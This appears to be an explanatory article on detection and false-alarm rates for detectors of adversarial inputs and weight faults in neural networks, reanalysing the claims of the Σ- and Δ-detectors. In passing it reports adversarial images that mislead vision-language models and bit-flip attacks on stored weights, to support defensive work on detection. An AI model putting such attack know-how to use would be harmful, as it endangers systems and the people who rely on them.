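# Detection Rate and False-Alarm Rate in Detectors for Adversarial Inputs and Faults in Deep Networks

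## Detection rate, false-alarm rate and the threshold that links them

Detectors for adversarial inputs and hardware faults are programs or circuits that run beside a deep neural network and raise an alarm when one of its computations looks abnormal. The network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The stored parameters of those layers are its weights, and one pass from input to output is an inference. An inference is clean if the network is uncorrupted and the input is normal and unmanipulated. Real detectors miss some attacks and faults and raise false alarms on some clean inferences, and reducing the misses usually means accepting more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

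### Adversarial inputs and weight faults

An adversarial input is an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make the network err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in the direction that raised the error of the image classifier GoogLeNet. According to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3 percent, though the two pictures look identical to a person.

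Such small shifts suffice because they add up. A unit in the network multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of *n* values by a tiny amount ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so the sum can change a lot even when ε is too small to see. Models much newer than those of 2014 still have this weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that subtly altered images misled GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in up to 97 percent of attempts.

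A weight fault is a bit or value in the network's stored parameters that has been changed by accident or by attack. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped single bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card that held the weights of ResNet50, another image classifier. Flipping one bit in one weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 percent to 0.08 percent, the worst result in 50 attempts. Flips at other positions within a weight lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

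The number format explains the difference. A floating-point weight stores its digits in one group of bits (the mantissa) and its scale in another (the exponent). *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) shows that a flip in the mantissa causes a bounded error, while a flip of exponent bit *j* multiplies or divides the weight by 2 to the power 2<sup>*j*</sup>. For the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, that factor is 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes roughly 3,277. A persistent fault like this one affects every inference until someone repairs it, while a transient fault, such as a momentary error in an arithmetic unit, affects a single inference.

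### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors compute a score for each inference and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. For example, SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), guards a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text. SAEgis uses the 256 internal features of the model that responded most strongly to attack in a comparison of clean and attacked images. To score a new image, it counts how many of these features are active in each patch the model divides the image into, then averages the counts.

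Four terms describe how well such a detector works:

- The detection rate is the share of attacked or faulty inferences that the detector flags. Statisticians call it the true-positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inferences that it flags, or the false-positive rate.
- An operating point is the pair of detection rate and false-alarm rate that one threshold setting gives.
- The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") consists of all operating points of one detector, traced by moving its threshold.

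Every ROC curve has the same two endpoints. Both rates are zero when the threshold is above all scores and the detector flags nothing, and both are 100 percent when the threshold is below all scores and it flags everything. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a baseline device that ignores its input and flags a random half of all events, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 50 percent. Flagging other random shares gives the other points on the diagonal between the endpoints, so a detector is useful only to the extent that its curve is above that line.

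### Why the two rates rise together

A threshold can catch every attack without false alarms only if every attacked inference scores higher than every clean one. In practice the scores overlap, because some clean images are odd enough to score high and some attacks disturb the network so little that they score low. When a clean image scores above an attacked one, any threshold that catches the attack also flags the clean image. *VoteAlign* (2026), which describes a detector for an image classifier, starts from this trade-off.

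The same work points out that when the permitted false-alarm rate is low, only the few highest clean scores determine the threshold. With 10,000 clean images and a permitted rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold must sit just below the ten highest clean scores. A designer could greatly lower the other 9,990 scores, and so widen the average gap between clean and attacked images, without improving the detection rate, because the threshold would not move.

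There is also a mathematical limit to what any detector can do with a given measurement. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved it in 1933. Let *x* stand for whatever the detector measures, let p<sub>clean</sub>(*x*) be the probability of that measurement on a clean inference, and let p<sub>attacked</sub>(*x*) be its probability on an attacked one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most α, the highest detection rate belongs to the test that raises an alarm when

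$$\frac{p_{\text{attacked}}(x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(x)} > k,$$

with *k* chosen so that the false-alarm rate comes out at α. One can read α as a budget. Flagging a given value of *x* costs some false alarms and buys some detections, and the best test spends the budget on the values that buy the most detections per false alarm. A larger budget extends the purchase to worse and worse bargains. Detection still rises, but each further detection costs more false alarms than the one before.

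The lemma assumes that the designer knows both probabilities, but for adversarial inputs the attacker controls the second. Designers therefore use clean inputs to control the false-alarm rate, setting the threshold so that a chosen share of these inputs score above it, as both *VoteAlign* and SAEgis do. They then have to test experimentally whether attacks score above the threshold.

### A worked example

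A simple model can quantify the trade-off between detection and false alarms. It assumes that clean scores and attacked scores follow normal distributions of equal width. As an example, a 2021 comparison reports one detector with a 90 percent detection rate at a 17 percent false-alarm rate.

On a bell curve, 17 percent of the area lies more than 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold sits 0.95 standard deviations above the clean mean. For 90 percent of attacked scores to exceed that threshold, their mean must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. The two means are therefore about 2.24 standard deviations apart, which is the sum of the two distances before rounding.

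Raising the threshold to 1.75 standard deviations above the clean mean cuts false alarms to 4 percent of clean inferences and still catches about 69 percent of attacks. At 1 percent false alarms the threshold is 2.33, which is already higher than the average attack score, and detection drops to 46 percent. At 0.1 percent it is 3.09, and the detector catches 20 percent. With curves of equal width, the ratio in the Neyman-Pearson formula rises steadily with the score, so no other rule based on the same score could detect more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Keeping 90 percent detection at 0.1 percent false alarms would require a score that separates the means by 4.37 standard deviations, nearly twice the current separation.

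Real score distributions can differ from this model. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) records how activity spreads through a classifier of small photographs and trains a second network to recognise the traces that attacks leave. Against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, the detector flagged 195 of 200 attacked images and 8 of 200 clean ones. Equal bell curves fitted to those rates predict 92 percent detection at 1 percent false alarms, and the measured value was 91 percent. Against projected gradient descent, which repeats many small steps of the same kind, the detector flagged 199 of 200 attacked images, again with 8 false alarms. The model then predicts 98 percent detection at 1 percent false alarms, but the measured value was 90.5 percent. Since the model's estimates can be close or clearly too high for the same detector, detection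 at a strict false-alarm rate should be measured directly rather than extrapolated from a looser one.

### From rates to alarms per hour

Even a false-alarm rate of 4 percent can produce many false alarms if the network makes many inferences. A network that processes 30 camera frames a second makes 108,000 inferences an hour. If practically all of them are clean, a false-alarm rate of 17 percent produces 18,360 false alarms an hour, or about five every second. A rate of 4 percent produces 4,320 an hour, and a rate of 0.027 percent (27 per 100,000 clean inferences) produces about 29 an hour, or one every two minutes.

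The person who answers those alarms wants to know how many are real. That depends on the base rate, the share of all inferences that really are attacked or faulty. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. With base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

If an attacker tampers with one inference in 10,000, the camera produces about 11 tampered inferences an hour. A detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 17 percent false-alarm rate catches about 10 of them but also raises more than 18,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,900 is correct. The table shows the results for the bell-curve detector at stricter thresholds under the same assumptions.

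| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per hour | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 90% | 18,360 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 4% | 69% | 4,320 | 1 in 580 |
| 1% | 46% | 1,080 | 1 in 220 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 108 | 1 in 52 |
| 0.027% | 11% | 29 | 1 in 25 |

Even in the last row, where the detector misses nearly nine in ten attacks, 24 out of 25 alarms are false. With a better score that kept the detection rate at 90 percent and the false-alarm rate at 0.027 percent, one in four alarms would be correct.

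Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in the logs of computer systems, and began with a medical case. In his example, a test gives the right answer for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do. People tend to leave the base rate out of such estimates, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

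He then supposed a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If its detection rate falls from 100 to 70 percent at that false-alarm rate, precision falls only from 66 to 58 percent. If instead the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 percent. He concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system far more than missed detections do, and that engineers should judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect. The formula shows that when attacks are rare, half the alarms are correct if the false-alarm rate equals the base rate times the detection rate. For the camera with 90 percent detection,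 that false-alarm rate is 0.009 percent.

Axelsson cared about precision because of its effect on human operators. He had no experiments on security staff, but he inferred from studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. When an alarm triggers an automatic response instead, such as a second run of the inference, a false alarm uses time and energy but doesn't reduce anyone's trust, so a system can tolerate many more of them.

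The base rate is the least certain number in all these calculations. Nobody has a reliable count of attacked inferences in deployed systems, and an attacker can strike once or a thousand times in a row. A persistent weight fault has no steady base rate either, because the share of faulty inferences is zero until the bit flips and 100 percent afterwards. The frequency of false alarms during the clean period is the same in every case, which is one reason to report false alarms per hour as well.

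### What zero false alarms shows

A detector's true false-alarm rate can be well above zero even when a test produces no false alarms. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication and might think it impossible.

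One version of NeuroTrace, trained on several attacks at once, flagged none of its 200 clean test images, which puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 3/200, or 1.5 percent. At that rate, a detector checking a camera's frames would raise 1,620 false alarms an hour. To support a rate of 0.027 percent, a tester would need about 11,100 clean trials without an alarm. Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 such trials. The camera produces that many frames in under three hours, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and do not count as independent trials, so the tester would also need varied scenes.

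### How papers of 2026 report operating points

Many papers summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random attacked input scores above a random clean one. This area averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would choose. In *NeuroTrace*, the area is slightly larger for APGD-DLR (99.68 percent) than for the fast gradient sign method (99.45 percent), a weaker attack. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector catches 89 percent of APGD-DLR inputs and 91 percent of fast gradient sign inputs.

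Ben Hmida and Khan also report detection at 1 percent false alarms, which ranged from 89 to 99 percent across six attacks on their photograph classifier. They used 200 clean test images per attack, so 1 percent is two images, and the false-alarm rate can be measured only in steps of half a percentage point. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 30 percent of their range, about 76 times the smallest step of an 8-bit image, and smaller changes may be harder to detect. The experiments did not include an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the input to evade it as well, so the detection rates apply only to attacks aimed at the classifier alone.

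SAEgis instead targets a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, setting the threshold at the score that 98 percent of 100 clean images stayed below. With so few images, if two lie above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.6 to 7 percent. The rate rose further in a test where the threshold was set on everyday photographs and applied to medical images. Clean medical images activated more of the suspect features, and precision fell to 69.1 percent at a detection rate of 92 percent. On a test set of 100 clean and 100 attacked images, that corresponds to 41 false alarms, a rate of 41 percent. A version that averaged scores from three layers of the model had a false-alarm rate of about 13 percent.

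Those precision figures also need to be recalculated for a lower attack rate, because half of the test images were attacked. In one of its best results, SAEgis caught all 100 attacked images and flagged one clean image, a precision of 99 percent. If only one inference in 10,000 were attacked, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 1 percent, as in Axelsson's medical test.

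Comparisons between detectors are fair only if the tester first sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate and then compares detection rates. Otherwise, a difference in thresholds can look like a difference in quality. For example, the bell-curve detector above has 90 percent detection at one threshold and 4 percent false alarms at another, and a reader who saw these two operating points under different names could easily mistake them for different detectors.

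## Ninety percent detection at 17 percent false alarms against a 4 percent design

The worked example takes its detector, with 90 percent detection and 17 percent false alarms, from a 2021 paper, *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*. In it, Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues at Delft University of Technology proposed two detectors for weight faults. One of them, the Σ-detector (sigma-detector), had a false-alarm rate below 4 percent at its best settings, which they compared with the older detector's 17 percent. But the older detector is for adversarial inputs rather than weight faults, and the high success rate they reported for their own design is not a detection rate.

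Köylü and his co-authors considered self-driving cars in which an attacker corrupts the memory that holds the network's weights and biases (constants added to each unit's sum). The attacker may break into the system, overflow a buffer, or use Rowhammer, the technique behind GPUHammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Running a second copy of the network and comparing the results would expose many such faults, but would take about twice the computing resources. The team wanted a method that needed fewer resources and worked on an already trained network without retraining it.

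### How the Σ-detector works

The Σ-detector counts the active neurons in each layer, which are those with an output greater than zero. The first layer of the image classifier AlexNet has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons, so if 100,000 of them are active, the layer's activation rate is 0.344. The designers hypothesized that each layer's rate stays within a characteristic range on clean inferences and that a harmful fault pushes it outside that range.

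The method has four steps:

1. Before deployment, the designer runs the uncorrupted network on a set of normal images. For each layer *i*, this gives the mean μ<sub>*i*</sub> and the standard deviation σ<sub>*i*</sub> of the activation rate.
2. During each later inference, the detector computes the activation rate *a<sub>i</sub>* of every layer it watches.
3. It records a warning for each layer where |*a<sub>i</sub>* − μ<sub>*i*</sub>| > *d<sub>i</sub>*σ<sub>*i*</sub>. The number *d<sub>i</sub>* is the allowed distance, in standard deviations.
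4. It raises an alarm if the number of warnings reaches a preset count.

The inequality in step 3 of the paper's pseudo-code is reversed, but the text makes the intended direction clear. The allowed distance and the warning count together act as a threshold.

A fault shows up mainly in the layers after the one where it occurs. When Köylü and colleagues injected faults into AlexNet's fourth layer, the activation rates of the later layers moved away from their normal values, and they moved further with more faults. Faults in the last layers are harder to detect because few layers follow them. Collecting the rates for this check added less than 2 percent to the running time in software, and the smaller of the check's two hardware versions added 0.46 percent to the size of an existing accelerator circuit.

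### The test and its false alarms

The team tested the detector on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a version of VGG. All three classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. The team used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set for calibration (step 1), the next 1,000 to choose the settings, and a third 1,000 for the final evaluation. They ran each network with 0, 1, 5 and 10 faults at random places in its weights and biases on the evaluation images.

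The designers tried 64 combinations of settings for each network, using four allowed distances, four warning counts and four selections of layers. For each network, they kept the two combinations that best separated faulty inferences from clean ones. All of the combinations they kept raised an alarm after a single warning. The best accuracies were 0.563 for AlexNet, 0.549 for VGG and 0.588 for GoogLeNet. These scores fit the later results if clean and faulty inferences had equal weight. Under that weighting, flagging at random would score 0.5.

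At the best settings, the false-alarm rate was 1.6 percent for AlexNet, 3.8 percent for VGG and 1.9 percent for GoogLeNet. At the second-best settings, the rates were 3.0, 0.7 and 4.4 percent. With 1,000 clean images per network, VGG's 3.8 percent is 38 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

Much of this comes from the number of layers, because each layer is another chance for a clean image to set off the alarm. For some settings, the designers set each layer's limit at the largest distance among the 1,000 calibration images. A new clean image then has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the limit in a given layer, since each of the 1,001 images is equally likely to be the most extreme. Adding these probabilities across layers gives a maximum false-alarm rate of about 0.8 percent for VGG's eight layers, 2.9 percent for the later half of GoogLeNet's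 58, and 5.8 percent for all 58. The measured rates were 0.7, 1.9 and 4.4 percent. By the same reasoning, ten times as many calibration images would cut these false alarms to about a tenth, but the wider limits would also let more faults through.

The other settings allowed three standard deviations. If activation rates followed a bell curve, 0.27 percent of clean images would fall outside that range in each layer, or at most 2.2 percent over eight layers. With all eight layers, the false-alarm rate was 3.0 percent for AlexNet and 3.8 percent for VGG, so unusual clean images are more common than a bell curve predicts.

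VGG's two settings are two operating points of one detector, because they differ only in the allowed distance. Moving from the record distance to three standard deviations raised the false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points, from 0.7 to 3.8 percent. The detection rate rose by 3.1 points for one fault, 3.2 for five and 3.1 for ten. Flagging about 3 percent more inferences at random would have raised the detection rate almost as much. This stretch of the ROC curve runs parallel to the diagonal, which explains why the two settings had the same accuracy, 0.549. An operator who has to answer the alarms would prefer the record distance because it produces fewer false alarms.

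A more complex decision rule would probably not have helped much. On AlexNet, Köylü and colleagues also tried three standard machine-learning classifiers, including a small neural network, and the simple range check performed about as well. The activation rates themselves seem to limit performance, since they reduce hundreds of thousands of neurons to one number per layer.

### Coverage against detection

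Judged by its detection rate, the Σ-detector misses most faults. On AlexNet at the best setting it flagged 3.6 percent of the inferences with one fault, 14.2 percent of those with five and 19.8 percent of those with ten. The abstract of the paper gives a different figure, a coverage that is typically above 96 percent. Coverage is the share of fault cases that the detector flagged or that did no harm to the prediction:

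$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{detected} + \text{undetected but harmless}}{\text{all fault cases}}.$$

Here, a fault is harmful if it makes the network's decision wrong. A decision is right by the top-5 standard if the correct category is among the network's five highest-ranked answers, and by the top-1 standard if it is ranked first.

Most random faults are harmless. Many change a weight only slightly, and others alter a neuron whose output is negative, which the network sets to zero anyway. A single fault spoiled the top-5 decision in 2.8 percent of cases on AlexNet, 2.5 percent on VGG and 3.4 percent on GoogLeNet. These rates are close to 3.1 percent, the chance that a random bit in a 32-bit weight is the top exponent bit. The match may be a coincidence, since the experiments also included whole-byte faults and the paper does not break down the results by bit position.

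Because harmless faults count as successes, coverage is high even without a detector. If 2.8 percent of single faults harm AlexNet's decisions, a system that never raises an alarm has a coverage of 97.2 percent. The Σ-detector raised coverage to 99.1 percent. With ten faults the improvement was much larger, from 81.7 to 97.0 percent.

Köylü and colleagues printed the share of harmful faults beside each coverage figure and told readers to compare the two. But they also wrote that the detector catches a fault with a probability of at least 96 percent when the fault affects the network's result. That is a statement about harmful faults alone, and it doesn't follow from a coverage of 96 percent. The published tables allow a direct calculation. The cases outside coverage are exactly the harmful faults that the detector missed, so dividing their share by the share of all harmful faults gives the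 miss rate among harmful faults. Therefore

$$\text{detection among harmful faults} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{coverage}}{\text{share of harmful faults}}.$$

For AlexNet with one fault, the result is 1 − 0.9/2.8, or 68 percent. The figures in the next table are from the paper, except for the last column and the coverage without a detector, which are calculated similarly. All figures use the top-5 standard and each network's best setting.

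| Network and faults | Detection rate, all faults | Harmful faults | Coverage without a detector | Coverage with the Σ-detector | Detection among harmful faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 1 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 68% |
| AlexNet, 5 | 14.2% | 12.6% | 87.4% | 98.3% | 87% |
| AlexNet, 10 | 19.8% | 18.3% | 81.7% | 97.0% | 84% |
| VGG, 1 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 72% |
| VGG, 5 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 86.7% | 96.8% | 76% |
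| VGG, 10 | 23.3% | 20.7% | 79.3% | 96.6% | 84% |
| GoogLeNet, 1 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet, 5 | 21.2% | 18.6% | 81.4% | 98.6% | 92% |
| GoogLeNet, 10 | 33.8% | 30.1% | 69.9% | 98.2% | 94% |

Only one of the nine results reaches 96 percent. None does by the top-1 standard, under which AlexNet with one fault falls to 53 percent. Some of these figures come from few cases. AlexNet's 68 percent is 19 of 28 harmful faults, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about four-fifths. The ten-fault tests had 183 harmful cases on AlexNet and 207 on VGG, and their shortfalls from 96 percent are far too large to be chance. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors* (Köylü, 2023), repeats the claim with the same tables and the same interpretation.

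Even so, 68 to 97 percent is much better than the raw detection rates suggest. In the same tables, the detector flagged 36 of AlexNet's 1,000 inferences with one fault, and 19 of those 36 faults were harmful. The other 17 alarms came from 972 harmless cases, a rate of 1.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent on clean inferences. The two rates were 4.3 and 3.8 percent on VGG, and 2.2 and 1.9 percent on GoogLeNet. A single harmless fault was therefore barely more likely to set off the alarm than no fault. With ten faults, the rate rose to between 5 and 8 percent.

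Whether such misses matter depends on how long the fault lasts. Missing a transient fault doesn't matter if the fault does no harm to the one inference it affects. A persistent fault stays in memory, so one that is harmless for one image could cause a wrong decision on the next, but the detector also gets another chance to catch it with each new image. The experiment scored one image at a time, so its coverage figures leave out both effects.

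Coverage can also mislead readers who compare two protection methods. Köylü and colleagues mentioned FT-ClipAct, a 2020 scheme that changes the network's activation functions so that faults do less damage. On AlexNet it reached a top-1 coverage of 95.3 percent, with faults that would otherwise have cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points. The Σ-detector's closest result was 96.9 percent, with harmful faults in 14 percent of cases. Dividing as before, both methods dealt with 78 percent of the harmful faults. The Σ-detector's 1.6-point lead in coverage came entirely from the milder faults in the Delft test. The team warned that the two studies used different data and different kinds of faults, so the tie, like the lead, is only approximate.

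### The detector with 90 percent and 17 percent

Köylü and his co-authors compared their detector with a closely related one that Si Wang and colleagues presented in 2020 in *Fired Neuron Rate Based Decision Tree for Detection of Adversarial Examples in DNNs*. The Delft team took the idea of monitoring activation rates from that work. Tan (2020) described the same approach as Wang's in *Detecting adversarial samples for deep neural networks through mutation testing*, a student project at Nanyang Technological University under Chip-Hong Chang, one of Wang's co-authors. The designer records how each layer's activation rates differ between normal and adversarial images and builds a decision tree from the differences. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the rate in one layer exceeds a certain value, and each result leads to another test or to a verdict.

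According to Köylü and colleagues, the tree detected about 90 percent of adversarial inputs on AlexNet, with about 17 percent false alarms. These rates are typical of a classifier that treats both kinds of error as equally bad. They would give 86.5 percent accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and clean images. A designer who maximises accuracy on such a set has no reason to give up many detections for fewer false alarms, although a deployed system that faces few attacks would need that trade-off.

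The false-alarm rates, 17 percent and under 4 percent, are the most comparable figures because both are measured on clean inferences, where the type of attack makes no difference. But the comparison also needs the corresponding detection rates, and those measure different things.

The two detectors are designed for different threats, and Köylü and colleagues explicitly left adversarial inputs out of their threat model. They assumed that camera images travel through a dedicated buffer that the attacker cannot reach, but an attacker could still alter the scene in front of the camera. They did not run the Σ-detector on adversarial inputs or the decision tree on weight faults.

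On AlexNet, the tree detected 90 percent of adversarial inputs and the Σ-detector detected 3.6 to 19.8 percent of random faults. Harmful faults are a closer equivalent to adversarial inputs, because attackers design those inputs to change the network's answer and most random faults don't change it. The Σ-detector's detection rates for harmful faults were 68, 87 and 84 percent for one, five and ten faults, at 1.6 percent false alarms. At AlexNet's second-best setting, they were 75, 90 and 89 percent, at 3.0 percent false alarms. Under the bell-curve model, the tree would detect about 69 percent of adversarial inputs at 4 percent false alarms.

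On those numbers the Σ-detector looks at least as good as the tree, but they are not enough to establish that it is better. The bell-curve figure is extrapolated from a single operating point. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, since one enormous weight can disrupt whole layers, while the tiny changes in an adversarial input need not move a layer's activation rate much. A fair test would run both detectors on the same network, once with adversarial inputs and once with weight faults, at a matched false-alarm rate of perhaps 2 percent. The Delft team did not run this test, and Köylü's 2023 thesis repeats the comparison unchanged.

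### Other detectors of the period

A false-alarm rate of 17 percent was not unusual at the time. In *Hawkeye*, Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019) complained that the best detectors of adversarial inputs still rejected many normal images. Dense-layer analysis, which uses a second network to examine the activation patterns of a classifier's fully connected layers, had a mean false-alarm rate of 22 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs.

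Researchers have reported much lower false-alarm rates for other designs. A year before their decision tree, Wang, Liu and Chang (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks via Layer Directed Discriminative Noise*, described a detector that adds noise to the weights of selected layers. This works because a network's output tends to change more easily for an adversarial input than for a normal one. On ImageNet photographs, with the compact classifier MobileNet, the detector detected up to 88 percent of adversarial inputs at about 5 percent false alarms. That is nearly the decision tree's detection rate with less than a third of its false alarms, although the network was different and the 88 percent is a best-case figure.

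SelfChecker++, which compares the evidence in a network's inner layers with its final answer, detected about 70 percent of adversarial examples and raised false alarms on 5.77 percent of correct predictions. The false-alarm figure excludes clean images that the network misclassifies. If the detector flags wrong answers more often than correct ones, as it is designed to, the rate on all clean images is higher.

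The choice of images also matters. *NIC* (2019) describes a detector that learns which internal states are normal for a network and checks each new input against them. It detected over 90 percent of adversarial inputs across 11 attacks and 13 models. Its false-alarm rate was below 4 percent in most cases, but on ImageNet the paper claims only a rate below 15 percent. The Σ-detector stayed below 4 percent on ImageNet, but it was detecting weight faults rather than adversarial inputs.

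Even so, Köylü and colleagues called 4 percent a considerable rate. They proposed following each alarm with a second check, the Δ-detector, which runs the network on a stored reference image.

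## Confirming an alarm with a second detector

The Δ-detector (delta-detector) relies on a trained network giving the same outputs for the same input as long as its weights stay the same. Before deployment, the designer picks one image as a reference, runs the uncorrupted network on it and saves the outputs. For an ImageNet classifier, these are 1,000 probabilities, one per category. To check the network later, the detector runs it on the stored image and compares all 1,000 outputs with the saved values. Any difference raises an alarm, even a change in the last digit of one probability that leaves the predicted category the same.

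In a hardware accelerator, the detector needs 4 kilobytes of memory and less than 1 percent extra logic. Its main overhead is time. When Köylü and colleagues ran the check in software after every inference, it added 99 to 100 percent to the running time, because each check is itself an inference. Running a second copy of the network would add as much, and they wanted to avoid that overhead.

### What the test of the Δ-detector measured

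The team tested the Δ-detector on 1,000 images per network, with these results:

| Network | False-alarm rate | Detection, 1 fault | Detection, 5 faults | Detection, 10 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0% | 66% | 99.4% | 100% |
| VGG | 0% | 64.3% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 0% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

Zero false alarms in 1,000 trials would, alone, show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 percent. But the expected rate is exactly zero, because an intact network that repeats the same arithmetic must produce the same numbers. This requires hardware that repeats the arithmetic bit for bit. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of their terms, and some parallel processors vary that order from run to run. A designer could ignore tiny differences, but that tolerance would be a threshold, and the detector could miss small faults that fall below it.

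About a third of single faults on AlexNet changed none of the 1,000 outputs. If each fault independently has a 34 percent chance of changing no output, five faults together should go undetected in about 0.5 percent of cases, and the measured figure was 0.6 percent. The detection rate was higher on GoogLeNet, perhaps because nearly all of its 58 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image, so a changed weight has many chances to affect the result. Three of AlexNet's eight layers are dense, and a dense layer uses each weight only once per image. Köylü and colleagues attributed the higher rate to GoogLeNet's size, but that explanation is less likely because GoogLeNet has only about 7 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 61 million, according to Köylü's thesis.

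The paper also reports 100 percent coverage for the Δ-detector in every test but one. The exception was GoogLeNet with one fault, at 99.9 percent, which the team traced to a numerical overflow that also occurred without any fault. Coverage was this high because the team compared the outputs of the intact and faulty networks on the same image. A fault that turns a right answer into a wrong one must change at least one output, and the detector flags any change. In a car, the camera image and the stored reference would be different images. A fault could then spoil the answer for the camera image without changing any output for the reference, and the test didn't measure how often that happens.

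### Running the recheck only after an alarm

The Σ-detector takes little computation but raises false alarms. The Δ-detector raises no false alarms but takes a lot of computation, so Köylü and colleagues proposed running it only after an alarm from the Σ-detector, which runs on every inference. The system uses an AND rule, reporting a fault only if both detectors fire.

At AlexNet's best setting, the Σ-detector flags 1.6 percent of clean inferences, so rechecking only those adds about 1.6 percent to the average running time instead of the 100 percent that rechecking every inference would add. Including the time to collect activation rates, the total increase is still below 4 percent. A camera recording 30 frames a second would need 1,728 rechecks an hour rather than 108,000, or 4,104 at VGG's false-alarm rate of 3.8 percent. A frame that sets off the alarm still takes twice as long, so a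 car that must react within a fixed time needs spare capacity for it.

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, similarly recommends reserving an expensive second test for people who test positive on the first, as HIV programmes do. But such programmes start with a test that detects nearly everyone who is infected, because anyone it misses does not get the second test. The Σ-detector misses most faults, so most faulty inferences would not be rechecked, though many of them would be harmless.

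The team also suggested using the Σ-detector alone for transient faults and running the Δ-detector at regular intervals to find persistent ones. One reference check per second on a 30-frame camera would add 3.3 percent to the running time. It would find any persistent fault that shows up on the reference image within about a second, even if the Σ-detector raised no alarm. However, the Σ-detector's false alarms would remain, because each detector could raise an alarm by itself.

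In the combined scheme, Σ's false alarms would work much like these regular checks. At a rate of 1.6 percent, they would trigger a recheck about every two seconds on average. The recheck would detect any persistent fault that is present by then and shows up on the reference image, even if an odd but harmless camera image triggered the alarm.

### The claim of zero false alarms

Köylü and colleagues claimed that the combined scheme would have a false-alarm rate of 0 percent and keep the detection rates of the Σ-detector, provided that the fault persists through both checks. They did not test the combination, because they thought the result followed from the separate tests. Köylü's 2023 thesis repeats the claim and reports no experiment. Its list of publications, which runs to May 2023, includes no later test.

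The claim rests on four premises:

1. The Δ-detector never raises an alarm on an uncorrupted network.
2. The fault that set off the Σ-detector is still there when the Δ-detector runs.
3. The fault changes at least one output for the reference image.
4. The cause of the Σ alarm was a fault in the network rather than an altered input.

The zero false-alarm rate depends only on premise 1. When a clean image sets off the Σ-detector, the recheck finds the network intact and dismisses the alarm. This holds even for an image unusual enough to set off the Σ-detector every time, because the recheck doesn't use that image. The persistence condition therefore only needs to hold for faults.

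Zero false alarms would also solve the base-rate problem. With *F* = 0, the precision formula gives 100 percent for any base rate above zero, provided the scheme detects anything. This is why the team could write that two alarms together guarantee a fault. The other three premises determine how many correct alarms are lost in the recheck.

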